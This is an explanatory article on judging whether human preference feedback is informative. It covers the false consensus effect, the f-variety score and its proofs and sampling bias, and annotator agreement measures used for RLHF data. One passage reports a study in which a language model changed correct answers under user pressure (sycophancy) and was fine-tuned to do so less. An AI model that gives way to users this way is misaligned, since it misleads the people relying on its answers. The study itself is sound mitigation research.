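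The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Chen and colleagues say they "boldly assume" it for dog and cat lovers, reasoning that people are drawn to beliefs that fit their preferences. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades as the false consensus effect.

### Do people expect others to agree with them?

Ross, Greene and House (1977) coined the name in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In one experiment, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. For 40 of the students, the board said "Repent"; 20 agreed and 20 refused. Those who agreed estimated on average that 63.5% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 23.3%. The even split alone is consistent with random choice, but the gap between the two groups' estimates shows that the students were not choosing at random.

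The effect is relative. It requires only that people who make a choice think it more common than other people do. Ross and colleagues give the example of a person who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers, who knows that few others would but probably thinks it less unusual than the rest of us do. Neither group has to believe that it is in the majority, and both can be wrong about the true share.

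The basic result has held up well. In the original study's story about a speeding ticket, students who would pay the fine estimated that 71.8% of their peers would pay it, while students who would contest it estimated that 51.7% would pay. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this with 7,827 people and got 72.5% and 48.8%. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* (Choi and Cha, 2019) found a significant effect on 10 of 13 questions among European American students and on 11 of 13 among Korean students.

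The evidence is less consistent for the kind of question annotators answer. Ross and colleagues also gave 80 students a questionnaire about themselves that included five items on personal preferences.

| Preference | Estimate by those who have it | Estimate by those who don't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bread over white | 52.5% | 37.4% | 15.1 |
| Italian films over French | 51.6% | 43.4% | 8.2 |
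| Being alone over being with others | 36.0% | 30.7% | 5.3 |
| City life over country life | 51.4% | 49.8% | 1.6 |
| Basketball over football | 36.7% | 37.7% | −1.0 |

The average gap is about six points, compared with 40 for the "Repent" sign. With only 80 students, all of these estimates are imprecise, and the true gap for city life could well be larger. Choi and Cha's study can't resolve this because it tested only the three categories where the original effect had been strongest, and preferences were not among them.

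The size of the false consensus effect also depends on how a survey is designed. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 analysis of 115 tests by Mullen and colleagues, which found a moderate effect overall. The effect was larger when people made few decisions and when they estimated other people's choices before giving their own. An annotator who works through hundreds of comparisons, each time choosing first and predicting second, would meet neither condition, so the effect may be smaller.

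People don't have to be biased for the third assumption to hold. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that one's own choice is a sample of one person, and that it is rational to learn from it. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the formula. If every possible share is equally likely beforehand, and k out of n people observed so far have chosen A, the best estimate of A's share is

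$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who has observed only their own choice has n = 1. They should estimate that 2/3 of people would choose A if they chose A themselves, and 1/3 if they chose B, so two rational people who chose differently would differ by 33 percentage points. The formula implies that this difference shrinks as people learn more about others' choices.

### Informed people who have all seen the same poll

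Suppose everyone knows from a poll of 1,000 people that 500 prefer A and 500 prefer B. By the same formula, a person who chose A should estimate that 50.05% of people prefer A, and a person who chose B should estimate 49.95%. If the survey offers predictions only in steps of ten, as Chen and colleagues' surveys do, both will tick 50%. Choices are then evenly split and predictions don't depend on them, so the definition wrongly classifies the feedback as uninformative, even though everyone answered sincerely.

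Experiments disagree on how completely information about other people's choices removes the lean towards one's own. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) put students into groups of four and let each decide whether the group would play a lottery. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had chosen to play, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right. Before students learned anything about others, their estimates leaned towards their own choices.

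In another version, the screen showed how many members of the student's own group had chosen the lottery. In seven of the nine groups whose members had not all made the same choice, students who had chosen the lottery gave lower estimates than those who had not, so the lean disappeared and even reversed slightly. When students had to work out the same number from their winnings, the lean returned in all ten such groups. A poll result may therefore remove the lean only when people see it on the screen, without having to remember it or look it up.

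Krueger and Clement found a more persistent effect. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many participants had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have worn it themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than the others. After the students heard that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed, the two groups' estimates still differed by 15 points. By the formula, one additional answer should change an estimate by less than five points at that stage.

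These students were not paid for accuracy, which may explain part of the difference from Engelmann and Strobel's results. People in both experiments were also not told the share in the whole population, which a good poll closely estimates. If a well-known poll showed an even split, some lean would probably remain, but it would be weak enough to make informed people look more like guessers than they are. A survey designer could avoid this by asking about a group that no poll covers, such as the respondent's own friends.

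### Guessers who think others would guess the same

The opposite error occurs when people pick options at random and then assume that others would pick the same ones. Their choices still split evenly, but their predictions now depend on their choices, so the group counts as informative when it isn't.

Even a slight tendency to expect others to share one's answer can make guesses look like real preferences. Suppose everyone is guessing, and half of them predict that 60% of people will choose the option they clicked, while the other half predict 50%. Those who clicked A will predict 55% for A on average, and those who clicked B will predict 45%. That ten-point gap is larger than the average gap on the five real preferences in Ross and colleagues' questionnaire.

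Guessers who know they chose at random have no good reason to project their choice onto others, since a coin flip is not evidence about what other people like. But Krueger and Clement think that people project their answers automatically, without statistical reasoning. In their first experiment, warning students about the bias did not remove it. If the click itself triggers the projection, guessers will project their answers too.

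The sandwich-board experiment suggests, however, that the lean didn't come from having just committed to an answer. About half of the students gave all their estimates before saying what they would have done, and the order made no difference. But these students understood the question and presumably had some inclination before anyone asked, which a pure guesser would not have.

A survey designer could check by asking people to choose between two invented names. Nobody can be informed about these, so a gap between the two camps would show roughly how much guessers project. A real question should be treated as informative only if it produces a larger gap.

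### Guessers who always pick the first option

If option A always appears first, a respondent who clicks the first option every time will always choose A. A group of such respondents would choose A 100% of the time, and their feedback would wrongly count as informative. The mistake comes from the first assumption, that guessers choose evenly.

Chen and colleagues shuffle the options separately for each respondent. Option A then comes first about half the time, so a group that always clicks the same position splits about evenly between the options. As long as the predictions don't depend on the order, the group correctly counts as uninformative.

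The wording of the prediction question can undo this. Suppose a careless respondent always clicks the first option and enters 70%. If the survey always asks what share of people prefer A, the prediction is 70% regardless of the choice. But if it asks about whichever option came first, the respondent will predict 70% for A when choosing A, and 70% for B, which is 30% for A, when choosing B. Across many such respondents, choice and prediction would be perfectly correlated, and carelessness would look like strong opinion. The question should therefore ask about a fixed option, or one selected independently of the order.

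Shuffling the options removes only the influence of position. Some people who know nothing about realism or liberalism will choose the word they have heard more often, and an annotator in a hurry may choose the longer response. Familiarity and length stay with an option wherever it appears, so the choices remain uneven and the feedback counts as informative. It is informative in the sense that the answers depend on something about the options, but not on the quality the survey asked about.

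### Everyone agrees, or nobody cares

If everyone sincerely prefers A, predictions cannot depend on choices because the choices don't vary. A measure based only on dependence between choice and prediction would score this feedback as zero. The definition correctly counts it as informative because 100% is far from an even split. But the definition would also count the feedback as informative if everyone had accepted a pre-ticked box or copied a shared source, so for a unanimous group it rules out only random choice.

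Preference data is harder to interpret when careful annotators have no preference. If two AI responses are equally good, annotators who read both attentively may have to pick one at random. Their choices will split evenly and be unrelated to their predictions, so the feedback counts as uninformative. That is right in the sense that the choices show no preference. Yet the even split is accurate, and a reward model should learn from it that the two responses deserve the same score. An uninformative result therefore doesn't prove that annotators were careless. Letting them declare a tie would help, but only if those who hadn't read the responses didn't also use that option.

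## The f-variety score and how it was tested

Chen and colleagues' definition only sorts feedback into informative and uninformative. Even a few careful people among a thousand guessers make a group's feedback informative, by the additive property, so a developer would want to know how informative it is. To measure this, they designed f-variety, which scores how far a group's choice-prediction pairs are from those of a group that made the same predictions but chose at random.

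The f-variety score is the distance between two tables. The first shows how many people gave each combination of choice and prediction. The second keeps the total for each prediction but divides it equally among the options. For example, if 40 of the 50 people who predicted 70% chose A and 10 chose B, the second table has 25 for each.

### The formula

The "f" in the name stands for a function that the user can choose. Total variation distance and mutual information are both built on members of a large family of distances called f-divergences. For an observed table P and a reference table Q, one divides P by Q in each cell, applies the function f to the ratio, and averages the results with the cells of Q as weights:

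$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{\text{cells}} Q \, f\!\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)$$

The function must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. It must also equal 0 at 1, so that a cell where the two tables agree adds nothing. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) lists many such functions. For example, $t \log t$ gives relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence), and $(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

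With N options, the reference table has P(s)/N in every cell for the predicted share s, so f-variety is

$$V_f = D_f\!\left(P(c,s) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{N}P(s)\right)$$

The easiest version to work with uses total variation distance:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c,s}\left|\,P(c,s)-\tfrac{1}{N}P(s)\right|$$

If there are only two options, any excess of A over the even split is matched by an equal shortage of B, and the formula becomes

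$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\left|\,P(A,s)-P(B,s)\right|$$

For each prediction, the calculation takes the absolute difference between the share of the whole group that made it and chose A and the share that made it and chose B. The result is half the sum of these differences. It ranges from 0 to 0.5 and reaches 0.5 if everyone who made the same prediction also made the same choice.

### Four groups and their scores

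In the following groups, each member predicts that either 30% or 70% of people will choose A.

| Group | A, predicted 30% | A, predicted 70% | B, predicted 30% | B, predicted 70% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided opinion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half divided, half guessing | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| 80% choose A, predictions unrelated | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

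In the divided group, A and B differ by 0.3 at each prediction. These differences sum to 0.6, and the score is half of that, 0.3. The guessers score zero, although their choices split as evenly as those of the divided group. When the two groups are mixed in equal parts, each difference falls to 0.15, and so does the score.

The last group also scores 0.3, but its predictions are unrelated to its choices, and the whole score comes from the lopsided vote. A developer who sees a score of 0.3 can therefore tell that the group is some distance from guessing, but has to look at the vote itself to see whether the group is divided or largely agrees.

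The vote split also sets a minimum for the score. If a share q of the group chose A, the score is at least the distance between q and one half, whatever anybody predicted. The predictions raise the score above this minimum only if A has the majority among people who made some predictions and B has it among people who made others. Suppose 50% of the group chose A and predicted the higher share, 30% chose A and predicted the lower share, 5% chose B and predicted the higher share, and 15% chose B and predicted the lower share. Of those who chose A, 62.5% predicted the higher share, compared with 25% of those who chose B. But A leads at both predictions, so the score is still exactly 0.3. The prediction question therefore contributes most when the vote is close, the case Chen and colleagues introduced it for.

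Relative entropy can separate the two ingredients. With that choice of f, and logarithms to base 2, the score splits exactly into

$$V_{\text{KL}} = \underbrace{I(\text{choice};\text{prediction})}_{\text{dependence}} + \underbrace{\log_2 N - H(\text{choice})}_{\text{lopsidedness}}$$

where I is mutual information and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ N for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. The divided group gets 0.28 bits from dependence and nothing from lopsidedness, and the 80–20 group the reverse. In the example where A leads at both predictions, this version adds 0.07 bits for the dependence that the total variation version missed. A developer who wants to know why a group scored well could report both terms.

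No version of the score detects a reversed dependence, and neither do total variation distance and mutual information in general. The score therefore cannot confirm that people lean towards their own choices.

### Why guessers always lower the score

Chen and colleagues prove that f-variety has two properties, which they call separation and monotonicity. Separation means the score is zero if the feedback is uninformative and positive otherwise. Monotonicity means the score falls as the share of uninformative respondents rises.

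Separation follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function f over several values is at least f of their average. The values here are the ratios P/Q. Their average, weighted by Q, is the sum of all the cells of P, which is 1. The score is therefore at least f(1), which is zero. If f bends at 1 (strict convexity at 1), the score can be zero only if every ratio is 1. The observed table is then identical to the reference table, which is the definition of uninformative feedback. The V-shaped function behind total variation distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}|t-1|$, meets this condition because its corner is at 1.

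Monotonicity also requires joint convexity. If one mixes two observed tables, and mixes their reference tables in the same proportions, the divergence between the mixtures is at most the average of the two original divergences, weighted by those proportions. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) states this result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it also applies to survey answers.

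Suppose a share g of a group is guessing. Let P be the table of the careful members and P* their reference table. Let R be the table of the guessers, which is also its own reference table because they choose at random. The table for the whole group is (1 − g)P + gR. A reference table depends only on how many people made each prediction, and these counts add up across the two parts, so the reference for the whole group is (1 − g)P* + gR. Joint convexity then gives

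$$V_{\text{group}} \le (1-g)\,D_f(P\,\|\,P^*) + g\,D_f(R\,\|\,R) = (1-g)\,V_{\text{careful}}$$

The second divergence is zero because it compares R with itself, so a group that is half guessers can have at most half the score of its careful members. By the same argument, adding more guessers lowers the score further, even if their predictions differ from everyone else's.

For the total variation version, the inequality becomes an equality. Subtracting the reference table from the group's table cancels the two gR terms and leaves (1 − g)(P − P*), so every difference is multiplied by 1 − g, and so is their sum. Other versions fall faster, as happens when guessers with the same spread of predictions replace half of the divided group.

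| Version | Divided group | Half replaced by guessers | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Relative entropy (bits) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 24% |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.09 | 25% |

The total variation score is exactly proportional to the share of careful people, so it is easy to interpret when comparing two groups that would have the same table if everyone answered carefully. If one scores 0.24 and the other 0.12, the second has half the share of careful people. A single group's score is not enough to work out that share, because a score of 0.15 could come from the divided group with half of its members guessing, or from a fully careful group in which 65% chose A and the predictions added nothing.

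### Why mutual information can rise when guessers join

Mutual information also compares the observed table with a reference table, but it builds the reference from the actual totals for each choice instead of assuming an even split. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) describes the general form, mutual f-information, which is zero whenever the two variables are independent. Such a measure can rise when guessers join a group, as the example of mixing them with the clear-favorite group showed.

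In a more extreme example, 80% of a careful group choose A, and everyone in that group predicts that 70% of people will choose it. The guessers have heard that A is unpopular, so they all predict 30%. A person's prediction therefore shows which group they belong to.

| Share guessing | Mutual information (bits) | f-variety (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.057 | 0.225 |
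| 50% | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| 75% | 0.053 | 0.075 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information gives the fully careful group the same score as the guessers and ranks the half-and-half mixture highest. A company that used it to compare annotation teams could reward the team with more careless members. f-variety avoids this because its reference table always has an even split, which is what guessers produce. The relative entropy version includes mutual information as one of its two terms, but whenever adding guessers raises that term, the other term, lopsidedness, falls by more. At 50% guessing, mutual information is 0.073 bits and lopsidedness is 0.066, for a total of 0.139, half the fully careful group's score of 0.278.

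### Simulated groups and small samples

To check the score numerically, Chen and colleagues simulated groups of 100 to 1,000 people that included non-experts, who choose at random. They drew the non-experts' predictions from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The paper's text gives the distribution's parameters as 2 and 2, for an average prediction of 50%, but a figure caption gives them as 2 and 3, for an average of 40%. This discrepancy doesn't matter because the predictions are unrelated to the choices either way. The scores fell as the share of non-experts rose, as the proof requires. However, the simulated people behave as the theory assumes, so these results don't test whether real guessers do.

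Sample size matters more for f-variety than for a simple vote count. The proofs concern the true distribution of answers, but a survey yields only a sample. When people guess, their answers almost never split exactly evenly at every prediction in a sample. If nine people predict 40%, for example, at least five must have made the same choice. The formula takes the absolute value of each chance difference, so the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the score is too high on average.

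This error is easy to estimate for guessers because their true score is zero. If n guessers are spread evenly over K predictions, their average score is about $0.4\sqrt{K/n}$. A survey that accepts predictions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points has K = 11.

| People | Average score if guessers use 11 predictions | Average score if they use only 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
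| 215 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 441 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With 100 people, pure guessers can therefore score almost as high as the half-careful mixture in the worked example, whose true score is 0.15. The same pattern holds for total variation distance in general. In *Minimax Estimation of the L_1 Distance*, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) prove that calculating the distance directly from observed frequencies gives a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{S/n}$ for S categories, so the sample must be much larger than the number of categories for this error to be small. They also construct estimators that do about as well with n observations as the direct calculation does with n ln n. But their results hold only up to constant factors and are most useful with very many categories, so the gain with 11 predictions could be small.

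The steps between allowed answers to the prediction question can be too fine or too coarse. If everyone gave a different percentage, each prediction would come from only one person, and the sample score would be 0.5, the maximum, even if they had all guessed. Wider steps prevent this but can hide real differences. If the survey treated 30% and 70% as the same answer, the divided group's score would drop from 0.3 to zero.

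To calculate what guessers would have scored in the same survey, one can also keep every prediction, replace every choice with a coin flip, and recalculate the score, repeating this about a thousand times. For 100 people spread evenly over 11 predictions, the scores would average 0.13 and mostly lie between 0.07 and 0.19. So a group that scored 0.15 could not be distinguished from guessers, while one that scored 0.3 clearly could.

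### The surveys about athletes and comedians

For real answers, nobody knows the true share of guessers, so Chen and colleagues used familiarity with the subject to predict which group should score higher. People who said they were familiar with it should guess less than people who were not, so a good measure should give them the higher score. Chen and colleagues also calculated a baseline score for comparison.

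One survey asked 656 people to compare athletes. Of these, 215 watched sports and 441 did not. The other asked 632 people to compare stand-up comedians. Half of the questions were about native comedians and half about foreign ones.

| Questions | Number | Familiar group higher by f-variety | Familiar group higher by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Native comedians | 4 | 4 | 1 |
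| Foreign comedians | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 8 |

If f-variety ranked the groups at random, it would put the expected group on top for at least 13 of the 15 questions only about 0.4% of the time. The baseline's eight of 15 is about what random ranking would produce. But the 0.4% figure assumes that the questions are independent, and they aren't, because the same people answered several of them. A few sports watchers with unusual predictions could affect all seven athlete questions. The results favor f-variety, but they come from only 15 questions on two similar subjects, and four questions about native comedians account for most of its advantage over the baseline.

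Small-sample error could have produced some of this advantage. There were fewer than half as many sports watchers as other people, so chance would have raised their score more. If everyone had guessed at random, choosing each of the 11 predictions equally often, the watchers would have scored about 0.09 on average and the others about 0.06. F-variety would then have tended to favor the group expected to score higher, even though its guesses were no more informative. Chen and colleagues addressed this by resampling to compare equal-sized samples from the two groups.

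Equal sizes make the comparison much fairer but don't remove all of the error, which also depends on how widely a group's predictions are spread. With 215 guessers, the score is about 0.09 if they use all 11 predictions and about 0.05 if they use only three, a larger difference than the one due to group size. If people who know a subject make more varied predictions, their score will be slightly too high even in samples of equal size. If people who know little spread their predictions across the scale, the error works against the expected result. Repeating the calculation for each group with coin flips in place of choices would correct for both size and spread.

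### Is familiarity a good yardstick?

The test also relies on people's reports of their own knowledge. Some people who say they follow comedy may not know the two comedians in a question, and some who don't follow it may have a firm opinion about both. Such errors make the two groups more alike, so f-variety might have done better with a more accurate measure of what people know.

A more serious problem is that the groups may differ in opinion as well as in knowledge. Suppose everyone answers carefully, but sports fans split 60–40 between two athletes because both are excellent, while other people split 90–10 because one is much more likeable. If predictions add nothing, the fans score 0.1 and the others 0.4, so the fans seem less informative even though nobody guessed. If the fans' opinions were instead the more lopsided ones, the fans would score higher and the measure would seem to have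 worked, even though the gap came from opinion rather than knowledge.

Fame creates a similar problem. People who know only one of the two names will probably choose it, and the lopsided vote raises the unfamiliar group's score. Even a perfect measure of the distance from guessing could therefore rank the unfamiliar group first on some questions.

Chen and colleagues also compared easy questions with hard ones, reasoning that people are more likely to guess when a question is hard. This avoids deciding who is familiar with the subject. But it compares opinions about different things, so an easy question may score higher simply because most people prefer the same option.

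Comparing people's answers with an outcome they are supposed to predict would be a stronger test. Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, asked people whether they intended to buy a new product and what they thought others would choose. They used the predictions to identify individual respondents who produce dependable data, and in three online experiments the corrected purchase intentions were closer to what happened. Unlike f-variety, their method identifies individuals and has been compared with real outcomes. But such a test requires an outcome, and there is none for a question like which of two goldfish poems is better.

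### From surveys to preference data

Chen and colleagues' two surveys each asked hundreds of people a few questions. Neither involved AI responses, and no published study seems to have applied f-variety to preference data for AI. Two newer proposals for scoring data without ground truth don't cite the f-variety work: *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which covers preference labels, and *Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before combining them. The checks it lists use repeated questions, different wordings, shuffled order and differences in how groups interpret a question, but not predictions about other people.

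In the closest use in AI training, a language model makes the predictions instead. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to stop a model from giving in to users who insist on a wrong answer. They had the model answer the same true/false question several times, each time also predicting what share of all its answers would be "true". They then used Bayesian truth serum to reward accurate predictions and answers that were more common than predicted. After this training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

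The predictions were an important part of that score, since the improvement disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the reward for accurate predictions. But another scoring rule, which uses no predictions and gives higher rewards for rarer answers, had a similar effect. The experiment also used a model's answers to factual questions, so it shows that choice-prediction pairs can be useful in training, but not that f-variety can find careless annotators.

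The main practical obstacle is the number of people the score requires. InstructGPT's developers usually had one contractor judge each comparison, and dependence can't be measured from one person's choice and prediction. Asking 500 people about every comparison would cost far too much, but a developer could do so for a small sample to learn which kinds of question people answer with care.

Another option is to pool the pairs from many comparisons. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A in one comparison, and everyone predicts that 70% will choose A. In a second comparison, 80% prefer B, and everyone predicts that 30% will choose A. Pooling these answers in equal parts gives exactly the same table as the divided group, with a score of 0.3. If annotators had clicked at random in both comparisons, the pooled score would be zero however well their predictions matched the responses, because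 a mixture of uninformative groups is uninformative.

Because of joint convexity, the true pooled score is at most the average of the scores for the separate comparisons. It can be much lower. If all annotators had predicted 50% in both comparisons, for example, the two majorities would have cancelled out like those of the two towns. A low pooled score would be hard to interpret, but a high one would be evidence against random clicking, provided guessers don't base their predictions on their own clicks. With 10,000 pooled answers, guessers would score only about 0.01 by chance. The method would require one extra question per comparison and no extra annotators, but nobody appears to have tried it.

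## What agreement between annotators does and does not show

Preference datasets almost never record what annotators expect other people to choose, so nobody can calculate f-variety for them. Developers usually measure agreement instead, by giving some items to two or more annotators and counting how often the answers match. They are then using another person's answer as a proxy for the annotator's private opinion.

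### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose two people judge the same 100 comparisons.

| | Second chose A | Second chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First chose B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They match on 80 comparisons, so raw agreement is 80%. But two people flipping coins would match on about 50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. The totals give the agreement to expect by chance, here 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

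$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is negative if one annotator usually gives the opposite of the other's answer, a reversal that mutual information does not reveal.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when many annotators each judge different items, as is usual in preference data. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends it for that case. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. In the table, 20% of the pairs of answers differ, against an expected 50.25%, so alpha is also about 0.60. For ratings, alpha can weight each disagreement by the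 squared distance between the ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators.

### When nearly all answers are the same

Kappa can be close to zero even if annotators agree on almost everything. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters checked candidate items, and each approved 95% of them. The reported percentages imply roughly this table:

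| | Second approved | Second rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approved | 90.2% | 4.8% | 95% |
| First rejected | 4.8% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Total | 95% | 5% | 100% |

The raters gave the same answer on 90.4% of items, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is −0.01. Knowing which items one rater rejected doesn't help in guessing which items the other rejected. Kappa, like mutual information, is calculated relative to each rater's totals, so it isn't higher just because both raters favor the same answer.

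*BanTMedQA* also reports a score of 0.81 on a variant of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. That variant makes sense for checking whether raters guessed at random, but it is misleading if they may have approved everything without reading, because two such raters would get a perfect score.

This problem is less serious for comparisons of two responses. If the software shuffles their order, A and B each win about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. The problem is more serious for yes-or-no labels such as "is this response harmful?", where most answers may be no.

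Kappa also falls when annotators have different thresholds. Kraus and Kroll compared two classifiers that flag controversial questions. Out of 7,795 questions, one flagged 87 and the other 1,052. They agreed on 87% of the questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Even if all 87 questions flagged by the first had been among the 1,052 flagged by the second, kappa would have been about 0.13.

### From low agreement to bad data

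Developers often take low agreement as a sign of bad data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped comparisons on which annotators strongly disagreed, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates a "true" preference for each comparison from all the answers, then scores annotators by how often they match it. An annotator with consistent but unusual taste would get a low reliability score.

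Inferring error from disagreement assumes that each comparison has a right answer and that careful people would find it. On subjective questions, disagreement can have several other causes, and different causes can produce the same agreement statistics. In each of the following invented cases, raw agreement is 68% and kappa is 0.36.

| Source of disagreement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Everyone would prefer the same response, but annotators flip a coin on 40% of the items |
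| Unclear criteria | 80% of annotators judge by accuracy and 20% by brevity, and the two criteria always favor different responses |
| Ambiguous items | Everyone agrees on 36% of the items; the other requests have two meanings, and annotators are equally likely to pick either |
| Taste | On every item, 80% of people sincerely prefer one response and 20% the other |

If a share p of careful people would choose the more popular response on every item, and annotators have a commitment rate of η, kappa is

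$$\kappa = \eta^2 (2p-1)^2$$

The commitment rate is squared because a match between two annotators is informative only if both paid attention. If 60% of annotators pay attention and all of those agree, the result is 0.6² × 1 = 0.36. If everyone pays attention but taste splits them 80% to 20%, a gap of 0.6, the result is 1 × 0.6², which is also 0.36. But a reward model should learn a unanimous preference when the cause is carelessness and an 80% preference when the cause is taste. Clearer instructions would help when annotators apply different criteria, but they would not change differences in taste.

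### Looking for the causes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines comparisons on which annotators chose different responses. These made up 39% of MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per comparison, and 24% of HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers read 50 such comparisons from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one comparison, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. The figures for underspecified requests were 20% and 22%, and those for errors in the responses were 14% and 24%.

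Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence shows that reasonable people could have disagreed, but not that preferences caused these annotators to disagree. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for a disagreement even when it came from a careless click. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

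Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people relabel 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF and explain each answer. The researchers traced 37% of the low-agreement cases to different thresholds for what counted as good enough, 29% to different criteria, 28% to highly subjective requests and only 2% to labelling mistakes. However, people who must explain every answer have little opportunity to be careless, so the 2% is weak evidence of how often hurried crowdworkers make mistakes.

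All eight reward models in a panel contradicted about 7% of the dataset's original labels, and mistakes were much more common among these. Where most of the new annotators also opposed the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to mislabelling. They let annotators answer that both responses were bad. Annotators often did so on harmlessness questions, which probably raised agreement there, and much of that agreement could have turned into disagreement if they had been forced to choose a response.

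### How much annotators agree

Before filtering, agreement on subjective comparisons ranges from barely above chance to moderate. At the low end, people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56% of the time. At the high end, three raters in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies in dementia-care conversations. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), fall in between.

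| Judgements | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 |
| MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, from differences in ratings | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2, direct comparisons | Weighted kappa | 0.49 |
| Dementia-care replies | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 |

The measures and answer scales differ, so small differences between the figures in this table mean little. The figures also depend on which responses the developer pairs. In the dementia-care study, kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 for two particular models whose responses were easy to tell apart. A developer could therefore raise agreement by pairing good responses with obviously bad ones, even if the annotators were no more careful.

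Filtering raises agreement much more. Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers for most of the HelpSteer2 comparisons and kept the three most similar. They then dropped the 10% of comparisons on which these three were still far apart, and kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping comparisons with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered similarly, has a kappa of 0.890. For the earlier helpfulness ratings, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an increase from 0.465 to 0.791 after excluding about half of all annotations.

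The filtered figures are poor evidence of quality because keeping the most similar answers creates agreement. With only two options, at least three of any five annotators must give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement even if everyone answered at random. The six-point scale in HelpSteer2 weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Filtering may still help training. A reward model trained on the filtered comparisons scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the best of more than 140 models at the time, though that benchmark tests only which response a model prefers, not how strongly.

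### Task format and choice of annotators

If some items were inherently ambiguous, people should disagree about them whatever format they use to judge them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's data. They had 33 graduate students judge response quality both by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better of two responses and saying how much better it was. Two students judged each item, and each used both formats.

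Overall agreement on which response was better was nearly the same with ratings (kappa 0.38) as with direct choices (0.40), but the students mostly disagreed about different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the students' two answers were at least three points apart. About 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous, and the two sets overlapped by only 25%, roughly twice what chance would produce.

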